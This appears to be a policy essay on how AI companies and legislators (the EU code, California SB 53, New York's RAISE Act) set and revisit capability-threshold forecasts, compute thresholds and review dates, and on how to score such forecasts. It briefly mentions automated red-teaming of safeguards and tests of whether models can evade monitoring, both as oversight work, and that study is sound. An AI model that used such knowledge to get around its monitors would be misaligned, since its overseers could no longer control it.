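Anthropic has a public forecast with a date in it, but in the Frontier Safety Roadmap rather than the policy or its reporting schedule. In the spring 2026 version, Anthropic wrote that it was plausible "as soon as early 2027" that its systems could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large teams of top researchers. It gave no probability and no date for returning to the question, so the forecast is a standing prediction by the terms used here.

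The same document shows Anthropic revising its safety goals in public. Each goal has a target date, and the company logs what happens to it. In May 2026, it moved the first phase of some ambitious security projects from May 15 to September 30, explaining that it wanted to put the staff and money into broader security improvements first. On the same day, it dropped plans for a new goal on data retention because it thought its internal processes would get the work done anyway. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* keeps the original wording of past goals. One was to build an internal system at least as good at finding ways around Anthropic's safeguards as all the participants in its public bounty program combined. Anthropic set a target of January 1, 2027, said it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and finished on October 6.

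An outsider can compare those dates with what happened and learn how well Anthropic plans safeguards. None of the four updates the company had logged by May concerned the forecast of early 2027.

In November, Anthropic changed its position on automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the change in the company's prospectus, the document that tells investors about a planned share sale. In one amended version, Anthropic had warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. In a further amendment on November 10, it said it had decided that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. But in the technical document published with Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic had written that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

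As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. The wording of the threshold allows this. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes AI capabilities improving at double the earlier rate, *or expects them to*, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and that progress seems likely to speed up further. Anthropic therefore has to make a forecast to decide whether it has met the threshold, even though its policy no longer has a forecasting step.

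The decision also doesn't fit the rest of the policy well. The policy requires an analysis between reports after either of two events, both involving a particular existing model. This decision was based on future models, so the policy apparently let Anthropic wait for its next Risk Report, possibly until February. The policy also requires an outside review when a report covers a *model* that has crossed the threshold. It is unclear whether the policy requires that review after the November decision if Anthropic still thinks no current model has crossed. A trigger worded as "whenever the company changes its forecast of a crossing" would have covered this case.

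Anthropic had said that AI could plausibly automate research by early 2027, and it is hard to say whether that was a good forecast. In November 2026, the company decided that its threshold had been met, based partly on models it did not yet have. If those models arrive in early 2027, the forecast was about right. The decision still matters for planning, because Anthropic had expected to finish most of its roadmap goals by the time AI could automate research. The targets it set in the spring were later than November: January 1, 2027 for automated investigations of attacks and monitoring of internal AI development, and July 1 for broad security improvements.

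### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has more fixed dates than Google but says less about the future than Anthropic does. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI assesses the framework every 12 months and, with some exceptions, decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. A promise to decide is weaker than a promise to update, and unless OpenAI publishes its decision, readers of an unchanged report can't tell whether OpenAI decided against updating it or missed the date.

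The framework gives no date for reaching any of its risk tiers, so it's unclear whether OpenAI expects the next one in six months or six years. The annual assessment wouldn't supply a date, since OpenAI could rewrite a tier or improve a test without predicting when a model will reach that tier. OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework* concerns the same kind of decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides.

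Besides its annual review, Google has a trigger based on the speed of progress. If models outrun the safety buffer, Google may adjust its alerts or test more often. Of the three companies' triggers, only this one depends directly on a forecast of growth being wrong. But Google can choose not to act, and it could adjust its alerts without telling outsiders that it now expects a threshold to be crossed sooner.

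### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in older safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyze, and reduce risks, and how they govern the process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%, so much of the shortfall came from things that no company had promised to do.

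The low scores are consistent with the missing forecast dates but do not measure them directly. Stelling and colleagues graded each written framework as a whole, so a company could have gained points for clear thresholds or good oversight without promising a new forecast. They also graded Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, when it still had a forecasting step but did not yet have Risk Reports.

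## What laws and codes require to be revisited

The EU, California and New York have all adopted rules for the most capable AI models, but only the EU's code of practice requires companies to forecast when their models will reach a more dangerous tier. The code sets no date for updating that forecast and lets companies keep it private. California and New York require companies to review their safety frameworks every year. California will also review each year the computation threshold that determines which models its law covers. That threshold already looks out of date.

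### The EU's timeline estimates

Companies choose whether to sign the code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed. The safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, so probably few of the 21 have duties under it.

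According to the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to creating, implementing and updating a safety framework. Under Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, creating the framework includes estimating when the company will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

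Measure 1.3 requires a company to assess its framework every 12 months, counting from when it puts a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined the framework, or soon will. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a material change in a model's capabilities or in how well its safeguards work. Whenever the company updates the framework, it must add a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what it changed and why.

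The yearly assessment comes close to a reforecasting checkpoint. It covers whether the company's procedures suit the risks, given its plans for the next 12 months, and whether the company has followed them. A company could answer both questions without estimating a new date for the next tier. Measure 1.3 also requires the company to keep the contents of its framework up to date, including its existing estimate of that date. A company that knows its estimate is wrong therefore has to correct it, but one that hasn't looked at the estimate since last year may not know it is wrong.

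The invented company from earlier could run into this problem. Suppose it put a model on the market in January, when it made its two-year forecast. By July the threshold is only six months away, so work on the safeguards has to start. The company should arguably reassess its framework at once, because its models' capabilities have changed materially. If it decides the framework is still adequate, its next assessment is due the following January, the same month a model reaches the threshold.

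Outsiders would have trouble telling whether a forecast had been revised. Signatories give their full frameworks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming them. The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Companies can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, and the expected date of a much more powerful model might well count as sensitive.

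The code has a shorter cycle for reports on individual models. A signatory must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that hasn't changed. Each report must justify releasing the model and describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could be used to trigger a new forecast, but the code does not link them to the timeline estimate.

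A company could easily make the link itself. In August 2025, METR published a sample framework for companies that want to follow the code, and its section on risk assessment includes the heading "Estimated timelines to higher tiers." METR's November version has a separate chapter on updating the framework, which covers the triggers for an assessment, its contents and the changelog. A company could turn the timeline estimate into a checkpoint by adding a line to that chapter that commits it to redo and publish the estimate at every assessment.

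### Pooling the forecasts

The signatories have discussed whether to forecast more often. Their taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, is meant to help companies apply the code consistently. At its March 2026 meeting, it considered having each company make its own forecast twice a year. The forecasts would then be pooled and the companies' names removed. Participants disagreed about how often to do this.

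The code already allows for such an arrangement, since a company's estimate may take into account forecasts it produced with other providers. Removing the names would let a company give a candid date without telling competitors when to expect its next big model. The protection would be imperfect, because only a few companies are near the highest tiers, and each could subtract its own forecast from the average.

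Pooling forecasts also requires signatories to forecast the same event. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, so one company's "next tier" might be a model that helps novices make known weapons, while another's might be a model that helps experts design new ones. An average of their forecast dates would mean very little.

Even with a common question, an average can hide the risk that matters most to a regulator. Suppose five companies each see a 20% chance of crossing the same threshold within a year. The average is 20%. If their chances were independent, the probability that at least one of them crosses would be:

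1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

AI companies use similar methods and learn from one another, so these chances are not independent, and the true figure would lie between 20% and 67%. The taskforce could avoid the problem by also asking each company when it expects *any* developer to cross.

The AI Office does not appear to have announced a decision on pooled forecasts. The taskforce met again on July 17 and discussed the safety chapter and copyright, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). The AI Office talked about monitoring models after release, using information on how people use them and how the models behave. That would improve measurements of present risk and might give forecasters better data, but it doesn't commit anyone to a new forecast.

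Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is no public sign that it has used these powers over a timeline estimate. Such a case might be hard to bring, because the duty to make the estimate comes from the voluntary code. The Act itself requires companies to assess and reduce serious risks, and a company without an estimate could argue that it does this by other means.

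### Review dates in the AI Act

The AI Act has its own review clauses, which bind the Commission rather than the companies. As passed in 2024, the Act included these:

| What the Commission reviews | When |
|---|---|
| The computing threshold for the most advanced models (Article 51) | "When necessary", with no date |
| The lists of banned practices and high-risk uses (Article 112) | Once a year |
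| The broad categories of high-risk use, transparency duties and the system of supervision (Article 112) | By August 2, 2028, then every four years |
| The Act as a whole (Article 112) | By August 2, 2029, then every four years |

The training compute threshold is the item most exposed to technical progress, and the only one without a revision date. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model belongs in the most advanced class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. These developments trigger a revision, but the Commission judges when they have occurred, so the threshold works much like a prediction that stands until the Commission revises it.

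The Commission can use evidence such as a model's capabilities and number of users to place it in the most advanced class, even if it falls below the threshold. An outdated threshold therefore does less damage in the EU than it would under a law that relies on computation alone.

Four years is a very long interval between the broader reviews. The first review of the whole Act is due five years after it came into force. Judging by the 2022 forecasting tournament, any forecasts the legislators relied on in 2024 will be badly out of date by then. The yearly reviews of banned practices and high-risk uses are better timed, but they focus more on what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, than on how capable the next models will be.

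Legislators can also change a law's dates without any new forecast of AI capabilities. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2, 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, moved those dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. The Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready.

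The lead time was longer than expected, but the risks were no further away. The Commission first proposed that the duties begin once it confirmed that the standards were available, with the later dates as a backstop. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which give companies more certainty but may have to change again if the standards are late a second time.

### California and New York

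California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) imposes three recurring duties. The first requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the developer sets and assesses its risk thresholds and what would cause it to update the framework. It does not have to include an estimate of when a model will reach a threshold.

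The second duty concerns models that a developer uses internally. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from that use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office. The three-month default is the shortest regular interval in any of these laws. The summaries describe the risk as the developer has assessed it, without a forecast. California exempts them from its public records law, so the public can't use them to check whether a developer's assessment has changed.

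From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report that pools and anonymizes sensitive information about serious safety incidents. Legislators could treat forecasts, which are also sensitive, the same way, so that the public would see at least the general trend.

The third duty falls on the state. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the California Department of Technology to assess recent evidence every year and recommend whether to change the definitions that decide whom the law covers. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists further deadlines on each January 1 through 2030, with columns for the filing date and a link to the report, so anyone can see if the department misses a date. The EPA's late air quality reviews suggest that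 being able to check this is very useful, although Californians might not be able to sue over a late report as the EPA's opponents did.

The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill gave the state's Attorney General the power to change by regulation which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed that power and replaced it with the yearly report, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. One argument for the change is that elected legislators should decide who a law applies to. The change also separates the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule. The drawback is that corrections take longer, because each one needs a new law. The National Law Review expects the yearly reviews to make the law's scope change over time, but that depends on how quickly the Legislature acts.

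Amendments agreed with the governor brought New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, much closer to California's SB 53. It now has the same yearly framework review and computing threshold. New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report every year. Illinois has since passed its own law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states concentrate on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Large developers will have to review their frameworks regularly in each state, but neither California nor New York requires them to make new forecasts.

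### The aging compute threshold

SB 53 defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer that has trained such a model, or begun to, is a "frontier developer". If its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has the heaviest duties. Legislators adopted the computation threshold in September 2025 as a rough prediction that dangerous models would need at least that much computation.

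Fifteen months later, Anthropic released figures that undermine the prediction. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital (2026) notes in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* that some of these models set new performance records. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, credits rapid progress in algorithms.

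California's definition counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and receiving feedback. Anthropic's figure also includes training after the initial run, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong in which the user backslashN reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed this. Anthropic may still have counted differently in other ways, for example when it built a new model on top of an old one.

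Anthropic probably remains a large frontier developer. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10²⁶ operations, and one such model is enough to bring a developer under the law. But the duty to publish a report when releasing a frontier model would not apply to the company's smaller models, though Anthropic publishes reports on them anyway. A new developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties as a frontier developer, however capable those models were.

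Most of the Claude models in question probably still exceed the EU's threshold. To escape it, a model would have to use less than a tenth of California's limit. But the tenfold difference could disappear quickly. Nesov estimates that methods which became available in 2026 let a developer achieve the same result with about a third of the computation. If that happened every year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would need:

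- after one year: 10²⁶ ÷ 3 = 3.3 × 10²⁵
- after two years: 10²⁶ ÷ 9 = 1.1 × 10²⁵

After two years it would have fallen almost to the EU's number. The factor of three is one forum user's guess, and progress may not be steady, but even a twofold gain each year would close the gap in just over three years.

It is less obvious how California should respond to this. The statute directs the department to keep the definition on models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", but covering every model above a fixed level of danger would mean lowering the threshold as algorithms improve. A model that could help build a biological weapon in 2026 would be just as dangerous in 2028, when it might be far behind the frontier and cheap enough for a small company to train. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier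 Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition burdens relatively benign models with unnecessary rules.

Another option is to stop relying on computation. The California Department of Technology has to consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. Computation meets the first two criteria well, since a developer plans it in advance and can state it as a single number, but it is harder for outsiders to verify. Nesov, who follows these matters closely, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, but concluded after Kaplan's post that several had probably used less than 10²⁶.

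One alternative is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after its initial training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on this measure, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. The Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical losses, yet Radar Digital reports that they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A law based on loss would have treated them alike. A measure based on computation does include reinforcement learning, though it counts only how much computation was used.

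Anthropic would rather combine tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and evidence of how far AI is developing its own successors. These measures are much closer to what worries legislators, but developers can't test a model before it exists, so they couldn't know in advance whether the law applied. California could keep a lower computing threshold as a first filter and use capability tests to decide which models above it should be subject to the full set of duties. That would be more complicated, but the law would depend less on one number.

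*Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Bateman and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that California's decisions in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. The definition could soon matter more within the state as well. In November 2026, the Governor of California announced next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the state attaches those standards to the present definition, an outdated threshold will exempt models from mandatory safeguards as well as paperwork.

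Even if the Legislature passes each yearly recommendation within the year, the threshold would be between one and two years old while in use. A threshold recommended on January 1, 2027, and passed that year as an ordinary California law would take effect on January 1, 2028, and the next year's correction could not replace it until January 1, 2029. With threefold gains each year, the computation needed for a given capability would have fallen to a third of its January 2027 level when the threshold took effect, and to a ninth when the next one replaced it. The statute requires the department to assess recent evidence, but the department will also have to forecast if it is to recommend a number that still works in 2028.

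## Writing a forecast that can be revised and scored

A company or government department that publishes forecasts has to word them so that others can later tell whether they were right. Anthropic's statement that AI could plausibly automate research "as soon as early 2027" is hard to score because it gives no probability, which makes it compatible with almost any outcome. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that AI would be capable of fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). That forecast is easier to score because it has a deadline and a rough probability, but in January 2029 people could still disagree about whether AI has reached that capability.

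A complete forecast needs an event, a deadline, a judge and at least one probability. The event is usually the hardest part to define, because companies wrote their risk thresholds to guide their own decisions and left themselves room for judgment.

### OpenAI's third tier for cyber offense

A model can reach OpenAI's highest tier for cyber offense in two ways. One is to build, with tools but no human help, working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.) The other is to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

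Two careful readers could look at the same test results and disagree about "many", "hardened" and "novel". Suppose OpenAI had wanted to publish a forecast alongside this framework in May 2026. For the first route, it could have asked:

> By December 31, 2027, will a named outside evaluator report that an OpenAI model built working zero-day exploits for at least five of ten systems, with no human help after the first instruction? The exploits must include at least one at each level of a standard severity scale. The evaluator will choose ten fully updated systems of kinds used in power, banking or telecommunications, and keep the list secret until the test. The model may use up to a week and $10,000 of computation on each system.

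A second question would cover the other route, perhaps with three security experts voting on whether the attack was new.

The numbers here are invented, and choosing them takes judgment. "Many" could reasonably mean two systems out of ten, or eight. The budget matters too, since a model that fails with $10,000 might succeed with $100,000. But people can argue about these choices before anyone knows the result, when it is harder to pick the answer that suits them.

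The question also needs a rule for cases where nobody runs the test. Counting a missing test as a "no" would let a company that had forecast a low probability improve its record by not testing. It would be better to cancel the question and disclose publicly that the test didn't happen.

Even a well-run test would not settle whether the model had reached the tier, because OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. It regards a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better tools and instructions may bring out more. It also treats a model as having reached the tier if it can't rule that out. So "Will a model have this ability?" and "Will OpenAI treat a model as having it?" are different questions. Outsiders can easily answer the second if OpenAI announces its decisions, and those decisions bring stronger safeguards into force. But OpenAI controls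 the answer, so forecasting it partly means forecasting how cautious OpenAI will be.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) would prefer to define tiers by the likelihood and severity of harm wherever possible. They think cyber offense is a good place to start, because minor attacks will probably come before major ones and organizations already report many incidents. A forecaster could then ask how much damage AI-assisted attacks will cause in a given year. The question would help check whether a tier matches the real danger, but it is a poor one for timing safeguards because it can be answered only after the damage has occurred.

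### Anthropic's test of doubled progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks easier to turn into a forecasting question, because one way to meet it is for the rate of progress to double. But when the rewritten policy came out in February 2026, readers could not tell whether this meant progress in what AI can do or the productivity of Anthropic's researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in what AI can do.

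*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR's estimate for the company's models was only about twice the old rate. Researchers who set up experiments faster may still have to wait for a training run, and many of their experiments will lead nowhere.

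Anthropic defines doubling the rate of progress as fitting two years of progress at the baseline rate into one year. In its example, computation grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a baseline year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double the rate needs an 81-fold gain, not the 18-fold gain a reader might expect.

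The baseline is the hard part. Progress has to be double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Nobody can measure the rate of progress in a world without that help, because that world didn't happen. The fastest observed rate depends on when AI's help became significant.

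A small change in the baseline can change whether progress counts as having doubled. If a model's score rises by 20 points in a year, progress is 2.2 times a baseline of 9 points a year but only 1.8 times a baseline of 11. Real estimates are at least this sensitive. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Brinsa reports that METR found scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025. Uncertainty about each model's score gave a range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9. Progress at Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would inflate the ratio. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About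 Twice as Fast* (2026).

An earlier baseline would change the answer again. Epoch AI, which designed the original index, had already found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over one two-year period as over the two years before, with the acceleration coming in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the rise of models trained to reason at length. A forecaster who treated the years before April 2024 as normal might have found that the pace of progress had doubled well before automation could explain it. Anthropic's rule about the *fastest* earlier rate guards against this.

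Lewis (2026) objects on deeper grounds in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement. Suppose the longest task a model can complete grows from one hour to two in one year, and from two hours to four in the next. Annual progress has doubled if measured in hours gained, but is unchanged if measured in doublings. Question writers can get around this only by naming an index and accepting that their question is about that index. The forecast can then be scored, although people could still disagree about what a rise in the index means.

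The question should also fix the data and the method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an estimate of about 1.7 became 1.9 once it included recent internal models. Epoch AI lists trend lines of several shapes that researchers can fit to data like these, from a straight line to an exponential curve. A version that settles these points might be:

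> By March 31, 2028, will METR report that Anthropic's best scores on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at least twice as fast during 2027 as from March 2024 to October 2025? METR will fit a straight line to each period, include internal models, and date each model from the day most Anthropic staff could use it.

The three extra months give METR time to do the work, and readers waited about that long for its review of the August report.

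This version leaves out the cause of the speedup. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but was quite unsure, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. A panel could vote separately on whether automation was plausibly a large part of the cause, and that question could have its own forecast.

It also leaves out Anthropic's expectations, on which the company based its decision in November that it had met the threshold. Acting on expectations is reasonable because, as Zinner explains, the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmark scores show it. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The material it had METR withhold also included forecasts of how future models would score. As a result, nobody outside the company can check later whether the expectation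 was right. A company that acts because it expects to cross a threshold should publish that expectation as a forecast, such as "a 70% chance that METR's answer to the question above will be yes."

### Choosing a judge

A company that judges its own forecasts can score them as correct when they were wrong. Even in good faith, people who predicted that a threshold was far away will tend to interpret borderline evidence as showing that it still is.

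Outside experts can also disagree. In August 2026, Anthropic stated that progress had not yet doubled, though SiliconANGLE reported that the company was less confident of this than before. METR thought it plausible that the threshold of two had been crossed in July, and calculated a speedup of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not been crossed that month. After METR published its later assessment, Ajeya Cotra, one of its researchers, wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. When the ratio is this close to two, a forecast needs a single named judge or an odd number of judges who vote.

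The judge must be free to publish a yes or no verdict, even if some of the evidence has to stay secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a precedent. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers had to take more on trust than METR would have liked, but for scoring a forecast, a verdict with redacted evidence is still much better than no verdict.

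More people may soon have the access needed to judge forecasts. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to host independent evaluators from several organizations, who would monitor measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. Forecast questions about those measures would be easier to settle than questions about thresholds if the evaluators publish the results regularly.

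### Fixed dates and rolling windows

A forecast's deadline can be fixed or can move with each revision. For a *fixed-date* question, forecasters might predict whether a model will cross the threshold by the end of 2027. For a *rolling* question, they might predict whether a model will cross it within 12 months of the day they answer.

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a crossing within 24 months and thinks every month equally risky. The chance per month is then about 2.85%, because 0.9715²⁴ is about 0.5. If no model crosses the threshold and the forecaster learns nothing else, the two forecasts go like this:

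| Date of forecast | Crossed by the end of 2027? | Crossed within 12 months? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 50% | 29% |
| July 2026 | 41% | 29% |
| January 2027 | 29% | 29% |
| July 2027 | 16% | 29% |

The fixed-date forecast falls by two thirds even though the forecaster's opinion about the danger never changes. The rolling forecast stays the same, so if it rose to 40%, a reader would know that the forecaster had become more worried about the coming year.

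Rolling questions are therefore better for planning, especially if the window matches the time a company needs to respond. The invented company described earlier runs tests every three months and takes six months to build its safeguards, so it should ask about the next nine months and start building if the chance of the forecast event is higher than it can accept.

Fixed-date questions are better for checking the forecaster. All four forecasts in the middle column are about the same event, so readers can compare them with each other and, at the end of 2027, with what happened. Each forecast in the rolling column is about a different period. But a fixed-date question becomes less useful as its deadline approaches, and somebody has to add a new one with a later date. Publishing both kinds takes little extra work, because a forecaster who has thought about when the crossing might happen can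 answer either.

### Six months without a crossing

By July 2026, the forecaster in the table has seen six months go by without a crossing. As in the earlier example of a 2% monthly chance, the forecast should fall because less time remains. With 18 of the 24 months left, the chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 is:

1 − 0.5^(18/24) = 40.5%

To justify 50%, the forecaster would have to think that the monthly chance had risen from about 2.85% to about 3.8%. Repeating the old number is therefore a fairly large upward revision. A company that published 50% twice might believe it was reporting no change, while a reader who did the arithmetic would conclude that the company's estimate of the monthly chance had risen by a third.

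How far the number should fall depends on when the forecaster had expected the crossing. In general:

new chance = (old chance − chance given to the months now past) ÷ (1 − chance given to the months now past)

With a constant monthly risk, the forecaster had given the first six months a 15.9% chance of a crossing, so the revised forecast is (50 − 15.9) ÷ (100 − 15.9) = 40.5%. But AI capabilities often climb toward a threshold, so an early crossing is much less likely than a late one. A forecaster who had given the first six months only a 2% chance should move from 50% to 49%, because six months without a crossing is weak evidence when a crossing was so unlikely in that period.

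Outsiders should also ask whether anyone would have noticed a crossing. If tests catch a crossing within the six months only half the time, the 50% should fall to about 46%, since a model may already have crossed without anyone knowing. For example, someone revising a forecast in October 2026 might have counted July as a month without a crossing, before METR's November review cast doubt on that.

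### From a single date to a full distribution

A forecaster who publishes only a median date leaves out what a company most needs for planning. Here are two forecasts with the same median, around the end of March 2028:

| Chance of a crossing by | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| June 2027 | 20% | 0% |
| December 2027 | 40% | 10% |
| June 2028 | 60% | 90% |
| December 2028 | 80% | 100% |

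In January 2027, a company that needs six months to build safeguards should start at once if it believes A but can wait if it believes B. A range such as "2027 to 2029", which the EU's code allows, would not distinguish A from B either, and nobody could score it without knowing how likely the forecaster thought the crossing was to fall within it. Four cumulative probabilities like these form a simple distribution that fits on one line of a report. They also allow for the crossing never happening, which is included in the 20% that A leaves for 2029 or later.

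### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score used in the forecasting tournament works well for yes-or-no questions, with lower scores being better. A forecaster who gave a 40% chance of a crossing scores 2 × 0.4² = 0.32 if no crossing occurs, and 2 × 0.6² = 0.72 if one does.

The score's main virtue is that it rewards honesty. Suppose a company believes the chance is 40% but publishes 20% to reassure its customers. If no crossing comes it scores 0.08, and if one does it scores 1.28. By its own beliefs, it should expect:

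- publishing 20%: 0.6 × 0.08 + 0.4 × 1.28 = 0.56
- publishing 40%: 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48

Any other number would also do worse than 40%. Of course, a company may care more about reassuring customers than about its score.

For a distribution over dates, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) extends the same idea. The scorer takes each date in the forecast, squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth (0 before the crossing and 1 after it), adds up the squares, and multiplies by the spacing between the dates. Suppose the crossing comes in October 2027. The truth is then 0 for June 2027 and 1 for the three later dates:

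- A: (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.4² + 0.2²) × 0.5 years = 0.30 years
- B: (0² + 0.9² + 0.1² + 0²) × 0.5 years = 0.41 years

A scores better because B gave too little probability to a crossing in 2027. If the crossing had come in spring 2028, B would have scored 0.01 and A 0.20. A forecast that put all its probability on the first half of 2028 would score 0.5 for an October 2027 crossing, because it was off by one half-year.

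The simpler *logarithmic score* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the period in which the crossing came. A gave the second half of 2027 a 20% chance and scores 1.61, while B gave it 10% and scores 2.30. This score ignores near misses, and a forecaster who gave that period no chance would score infinity. The CRPS is probably the better choice for capability thresholds, where being six months late is much less serious than being three years late. Readers can also begin calculating the CRPS before the crossing comes, because they can score the first date if June 2027 passes without one.

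Whichever score a commitment uses, the score should count every published version of the forecast for as long as it stood, as the tournament's did. If only the last version counted, a company could get a good score by publishing an accurate forecast the day before the deadline.

### Testing the revisions for drift

Readers can learn from the revisions before the outcome is known. An honest probability should not move in a direction the forecaster could have predicted. If a company says 30% today but expects to say 40% in six months, it already has reason to believe 40% and should say 40% now.

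The falling forecast in the earlier table seems to break this rule, since the forecaster knew in January 2026 that 50% would probably become 41%. But there was also a 15.9% chance of a crossing in those six months, which would have sent the forecast to 100%. The average of the two is:

0.159 × 100% + 0.841 × 40.5% = 50%

A likely small fall balances an unlikely large rise, so the expected change is zero.

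The economist William Nordhaus turned this principle into a test in *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987). The test takes successive forecasts of the same event and checks whether each revision helps predict the next:

this revision = *b* × last revision + a surprise

If forecasters use all their information each time, *b* should be about zero. If *b* is positive, they are reacting too slowly and spreading their response to news over several revisions. If *b* is negative, they are overreacting and then backtracking. Nordhaus found that successive revisions to economic forecasts tended to go in the same direction.

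Suppose a company publishes 20%, 26%, 31%, 35% and 38% for the same deadline. Its revisions are 6, 5, 4 and 3 points, which gives a *b* of about 0.8. After the first rise, readers could have guessed the later ones. The staff may have been reluctant to move far at once, which hurts accuracy. In the tournament, artificially shrinking people's revisions made their forecasts worse. Or the company may have spread out some bad news so that no single report looked alarming. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, but either would be a good reason to ask questions.

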